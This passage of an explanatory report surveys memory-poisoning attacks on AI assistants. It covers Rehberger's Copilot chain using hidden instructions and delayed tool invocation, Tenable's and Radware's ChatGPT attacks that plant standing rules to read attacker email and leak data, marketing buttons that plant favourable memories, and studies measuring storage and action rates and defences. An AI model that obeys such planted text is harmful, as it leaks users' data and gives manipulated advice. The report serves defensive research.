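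ChatGPT's memories can also come from more sources than before. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. Anyone can send an email, so a stranger's text may end up among the sources without the user opening an attacker's page. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes another source, an optional macOS feature that logs what the user does across apps and websites. These documents do not show that a hostile email can get an instruction through dreaming and into memory. OpenAI's three stated goals for measuring the new system are carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current, and they do not include resistance to hostile text.

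Rewriting could help or hinder an attacker. A process that looks for facts about the user might drop a strange command about images, or it might restate the command as a user preference, which would look more innocent than the original.

Rehberger's proposals are harder to apply to such a system. When a background process revises a summary, the user has no single save to approve. To treat untrusted content differently, the software would have to track which memories came from outside sources and prevent those memories from working as instructions.

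The advice to review one's memories is also less useful now. In 2024, BGR told readers that "You still control the memory", and a user who suspected something could open the list, read every note and delete the bad one. The summary page that OpenAI now provides is high-level and may omit details, and the list of sources under an answer may not include everything that shaped it, so a clean summary is weaker evidence than a clean list was. Removal also takes more work, because the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original in place, and the user may also have to delete a chat or a file, or disconnect an app. Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can switch back to the older saved memories, which they can still check one by one.

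## Later attacks on AI memory, in products and in experiments

SpAIware combined a data leak, caused by a bug in an app, with a broader flaw that lets a stranger's text into an assistant's memory. The memory flaw has since turned up in products from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as well as in ChatGPT. An attacker still needs a way to get data out, which has differed from product to product.

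### The same attack on Microsoft's Copilot

Rehberger rebuilt the whole attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sells to companies for use in Word, Excel and its chat app. He reported it in the autumn of 2025 and presented it the following year at DEF CON, a security conference, in Singapore. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* gives the details. Copilot can read a user's email, Teams messages and shared company files, so a leak could expose much more than the conversation.

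The leak came from a new feature that displayed small web pages inside a chat. Microsoft had stopped these pages from loading ordinary images, but they could still load other kinds of file from outside servers, which can leak text in the same way. Browsers can restrict such requests to a list of permitted sites, but Microsoft's list varied between Word Online, SharePoint and the chat app, and was often very permissive. As with url_safe in 2024, a user's protection depended on where they opened the assistant. In one demonstration, the user opened a shared Word document and typed only "hi there". Copilot followed instructions hidden in the document, searched the mailbox for a particular email and sent its contents to Rehberger's server.

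Microsoft gave Copilot a long-term memory in 2025. It was on by default, and according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to it left no entry in the audit logs that companies use to investigate incidents. Rehberger planted a false preference for Mandarin, and Copilot began answering English questions in Mandarin.

For the full chain, Rehberger hid an instruction in a biography of Albert Einstein. The user uploaded it, asked for a summary and got a normal one. The hidden text told Copilot to save a memory when the user next replied, a technique Rehberger calls delayed tool invocation and finds often gets past guardrails. Once the user replied, Copilot stored a note about how to handle passwords and codes. When the user pasted a secret into a later conversation, Copilot sent it to Rehberger's server.

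This note was more selective than SpAIware's, which copied everything, so it would have sent far less information, though of greater value. It was also easier to see because the small web page appeared in the chat.

OpenAI had closed Rehberger's first report, but Microsoft treated the memory flaw as something to fix. Microsoft told him in December 2025 that it had fixed the flaw that let attackers plant and delete memories, and on 5 March 2026 that it had fixed the leak, nearly five months after he first reported it. He thinks the memory fix probably consists of more model training and filters on incoming text. If so, an attack with new wording might still work.

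The leak also received a CVE number, which Schwartzman had failed to get for ChatGPT in 2024. MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the public record. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the vulnerability 5.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, and knew of no exploitation. Rehberger's attack chain also altered stored data, so the score seems to cover only the leak.

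Rehberger planted memories in the consumer version of Copilot too. Separately, he got the Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to send out what it remembered about the user. He isn't sure the two flaws ever existed at the same time, so he doesn't claim a lasting leak. Microsoft reported the consumer memory flaw fixed on 6 December 2025, but in the same month the security company Varonis reported another. According to the United Nations University (UNU), when a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, the page could write an attacker's instructions into memory. Microsoft patched this in August 2026 and says in its advisory that customers don't need to do anything to resolve the vulnerability. But UNU advises users to review and reset the memory by hand to clear any note already planted.

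Google's Gemini had the same weakness. In February 2025, Rehberger used prompt injection to plant lasting memories in it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists this attack among the real-world incidents.

### ChatGPT after SpAIware

OpenAI did put some barriers between untrusted content and the user's data, and two security companies found gaps in them.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) explains that ChatGPT hands web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which cannot see the user's memories. This limits what a hostile page can steal. But SearchGPT passes its answer back to ChatGPT, and that answer could include instructions from the page. SecurityWeek reports that Tenable's researchers could add memories as well as steal them. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk* describes a version in which the planted memory contained instructions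 to leak data, so the leak repeated in later sessions, as in SpAIware.

Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on its memory attack on 30 December 2024 and had asked for updates six times by mid-March 2025. OpenAI had fixed some of the seven ChatGPT flaws by the time Tenable published them together in November 2025, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns* (2025).

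Radware (2026) announced an attack called ZombieAgent on 8 January. By then, ChatGPT could connect to services such as Gmail, and OpenAI had tried to keep those connections apart from memory. A chat that had used a connected service could not use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that came from a memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that this separation was incomplete. When a user shared a hostile file, ChatGPT saved two standing rules. The first was to read a certain email from the attacker before every answer and follow its instructions, and the second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

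The first rule works like the remote control that Rehberger demonstrated in October 2024, since the attacker can change the instructions by sending a new email. The data left through OpenAI's servers, so a check in the user's app would not have stopped it. Radware also altered a stored medical history, causing ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. In another demonstration, the attack collected addresses from the victim's inbox and emailed itself to them, which SpAIware could not do.

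Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed.

Both companies sell security products, and Radware's post also advertises a webinar and a trial of its protection for AI agents. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of phrases like "silent takeover" in Radware's press release, and of a "100% success rate" reported without saying how many attempts were made. There is less reason to doubt that the attack worked, because Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug reports, reproduced it before OpenAI fixed it.

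### Companies that plant favourable memories

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Microsoft (2026) looked for memory poisoning in ordinary email traffic and found businesses using it for marketing. In a typical case, a button labelled "Summarize with AI" opens the reader's own assistant with a request already typed in, both to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source.

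Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests contained whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as helping a website "build presence in AI memory".

These figures measure attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether anyone later got worse advice. It says that success varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported cases in Copilot. It sampled only links in email, though, so it missed buttons that appeared only on websites. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, and the report includes search queries for its Defender software.

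Unlike a data thief, a company that wants recommendations doesn't have to get anything out of the account, so url_safe and similar checks are irrelevant. The planted memory also looks harmless. A user would probably delete a note about sending text to an unknown server, but could easily mistake a note that some website is a good source on personal finance for their own.

The user's click puts the request in the box where the user types. A defence that restricted memory only after the assistant had read a web page or a file would therefore treat the request as the user's own words.

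### How often a planted memory gets stored and used

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often these attacks work on six models current in spring 2026. For most of the work, they built simulated assistants that copied each company's system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting an uploaded file. They had to use leaked or reconstructed prompts for some assistants, so the copies are approximate.

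The researchers paired each of 700 documents, including court decisions, emails, patents and computer code, with a false memory. Of these memories, 500 were about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, and 200 were about how an agent, an assistant that can use tools, should do its work, such as where to upload exported files. The researchers inserted the same hostile text into every document, changing only the false memory. An AI model had developed this text by testing it on a stand-in assistant and revising it after each round of failures. An attempt counted as a success only if the assistant saved a memory with the meaning the attacker wanted.

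To test for later effects, the researchers started new conversations without the document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory, and half were not. The researchers ran the agent tests in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

| Model | Stored: false facts and preferences | Stored: instructions for an agent | Agent used it, related request | Agent used it, unrelated request |
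|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |

The storage columns are for assistants that write their own memories with a tool, as ChatGPT did in 2024. The last two columns apply when the memory is already in the model's context. When a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to save, the storage rate for false facts and preferences fell to 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and to 13.6% with Claude. That design is somewhat closer to the background process ChatGPT has used since June 2026, which the experiment didn't test.

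The wording of the request greatly affected the results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 saved the memory 97.5% of the time with one style of request and 2.5% with another. This fits Rehberger's experience in May 2024, when his web page failed until he rephrased it. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in copies of Claude's or Gemini's setup.

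Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of four real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked on the simulated versions, so the result confirms that the simulation was realistic and the products were vulnerable, but it doesn't give a success rate for attacks in general. The website test also measured only whether the false memory was saved, not whether it affected later conversations.

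### Differences between memory systems

A stored memory affects a model only when the software adds it to the model's input, and systems do this differently. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. They gave an agent a series of ordinary tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, put one piece of hostile text into the result of an early task, and let the agent continue.

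With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, four of the five systems stored some version of the hostile text at least 97% of the time, but its effect on later tasks varied widely. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 21% of later tasks with A-MEM and in about 8% with Graphiti, which had kept the text but retrieved it much less often. When the researchers tuned the hostile text to each system, the rate rose to 44% for A-MEM but only to 9% for Graphiti.

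An account with a long history was harder to poison. The researchers filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before starting a longer and more varied series of tasks. One system, Letta, still stored the hostile text 96% of the time, but the agent never acted on it.

In the experiment, agents in all five systems sometimes wrote the hostile instruction into new memories while doing later tasks, a form of persistence that Rehberger had not described. Deleting the original note might therefore leave copies behind.

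Dash and colleagues found a similar contrast between two agents running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the planted memory in 34% of tests and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, a memory influenced a later related request 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Combining the two steps gives overall success rates of roughly 5% and 43%. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, much as ChatGPT did in 2024, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent chooses to.

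### Defences

How well a warning protects the model depends on the wording, the attack and the model. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stored 94.6% of the false facts and preferences despite a plain warning in the system prompt. A longer warning, which an AI had refined using examples of failure, cut this to 1.2%, and the assistant still saved what users asked it to remember. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the longer warning, the rate rose to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi. Marking the document as untrusted, an approach that Hines and colleagues tested in 2024, kept the rate below 5% on GPT-5.5 but left it at about 70% on GPT-5.4.

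Another option is to scan documents before the assistant reads them, though the two studies seem to disagree about how well this works. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a fairly small model, Gemma-4-26B, flagged nearly every hostile document and no clean ones. Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against prompt injection, and the best caught only 68% of attacks. Retraining or adapting the defences for memory attacks barely helped.

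The difference probably comes from the form of the attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues scanned for instructions to an AI. Dash and colleagues also included false statements written as ordinary information, such as an invented company procedure for logging in to the network. The best detector caught 84% of the attacks with visible signs of an instruction but only 43% of those without, since a false statement can look like any other sentence in a document. Dash and colleagues therefore want the software to check each memory when saving it and to record its source. Neither study tested Rehberger's simplest proposal, which was to ask the user first.

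### From a stored memory to stolen data

The 99.8% storage rate for GPT-5.5 is limited evidence about theft because it covers false facts and preferences, most of which could not send data anywhere. For agent instructions, Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated results for the full sequence from storage to action, using one fixed version of the attack and loading every memory into the context. Out of 100 attempts on GPT-5.5 followed by a related request, 79 stored the memory and 62 led the agent to act on it. With an unrelated request, 85 stored it and 11 led to action.

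These 62 include kinds of sabotage other than data theft, and all of them happened in a simulation, where the judge counted an attempted action as a success. Memories meant to steal data were also among the harder ones to plant. For a real theft, someone has to open the hostile document, and the product has to let the data out. A product that blocks the data from leaving can bring the rate of theft to zero, at least until somebody finds another leak.

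The experiments could also understate the danger, because one planted memory can affect many later tasks. In the MemoryDojo test with a long history, the agent using the Memora system obeyed the attacker in only 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the runs. SpAIware's note also applied to every answer, unlike most of the memories in these experiments, so the low rates for unrelated requests may not carry over to it.

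Rehberger and Radware extracted data from Copilot and ChatGPT with the makers' defences in place, which the experiments did not test. Their demonstrations don't establish a success rate, and each describes a product that its maker has since changed. Of these sources, only Microsoft's email study shows people outside research using the technique, and they were trying to attract customers. Nobody has yet published a success rate for the complete attack, from hostile page to stolen conversation, on a product in public use.
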